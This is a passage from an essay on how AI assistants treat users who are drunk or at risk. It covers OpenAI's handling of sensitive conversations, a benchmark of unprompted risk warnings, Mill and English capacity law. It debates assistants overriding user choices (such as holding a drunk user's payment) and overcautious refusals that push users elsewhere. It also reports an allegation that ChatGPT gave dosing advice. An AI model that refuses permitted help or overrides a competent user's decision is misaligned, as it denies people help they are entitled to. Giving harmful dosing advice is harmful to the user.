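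In May 2026, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT short notes about earlier signs of danger, which it keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. The company didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also found no meaningful loss of quality in ordinary chats, which matters because an overcautious model annoys far more people than it protects.

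An assistant that helps a drunk person may also need to notice a danger that nobody has mentioned. *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (2025) tested whether 36 models would warn people of risks without being asked, using 416 everyday scenarios described in images or text. The best model identified the risk in 71% of the image scenarios and 64% of the text ones. When the researchers repeated the test, the leading models missed about half of the risks at least once. The researchers blamed unstable reasoning more than missing knowledge. Newer models have probably improved, but a model that gives the right warning only some of the time is a poor safeguard for a user who may ask just once.

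### Respecting choices and protecting people

John Stuart Mill thought that people should be free to take risks with their own lives. In *On Liberty* (1859), he imagined someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there was no time to warn him, a passer-by could pull him back, since he didn't want to fall into the river. If the danger was uncertain, the passer-by should only warn him, unless he was a child, delirious or in a state "incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". That exception covers a very drunk man. On this view, holding his payment until morning respects his choice because it lets him make it when he is able to.

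A system may wrongly treat a bad decision as evidence of impairment. A sober man is entitled to put his savings into a friend's doubtful business. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision is not enough to show that someone can't decide, and whoever decides for a person who lacks capacity must consider whether he is likely to regain it and whether the decision can wait. An assistant could likewise judge impairment from how the user writes and what he says he has drunk, rather than from whether the investment seems wise.

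Users can also settle part of the dispute in advance. A man who knows he makes bad decisions when drunk could tell his assistant, while sober, to hold any payment over $500 after midnight. The assistant would then be enforcing his own wishes, as it does with a Trusted Contact. But the people who most need such a rule may be the least likely to set one.

The strongest practical objection to refusing is that the person may do something worse. A drunk driver who can't switch on driver assistance may drive home without it. IIHS has found little evidence that assistance prevents crashes in general, but it may still help drunk drivers, who often drift out of their lane. If it does, withholding the feature while still letting them drive could make the roads more dangerous. Cars that can safely carry a drunk passenger without supervision would remove the dilemma.

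A chatbot's flat refusal may send a suicidal user to another chatbot with weaker safeguards, or teach him to hide his feelings. Someone who has already taken a dangerous mixture of drugs and asks whether it is safe needs to be told that it isn't, what symptoms to look for and whom to call. If the chatbot refuses to discuss drugs, he may wait too long to get help. But a chatbot that gives dosing advice to someone planning to take drugs may make the risk seem manageable, as Sam Nelson's mother alleges ChatGPT did.

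OpenAI's current approach, called safe completion, is to refuse the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest. That avoids the worst effects of a refusal, but it depends on separating the two parts correctly. Chatbot makers have a simpler rule for planned violence. OpenAI, for example, revokes the access of users who seem to be planning it. Cutting someone off is easier to justify when other people are in danger, but the user may then carry on where nobody is watching. If the company never considers whether to warn anyone, the ban protects its service more than the user's possible victims.
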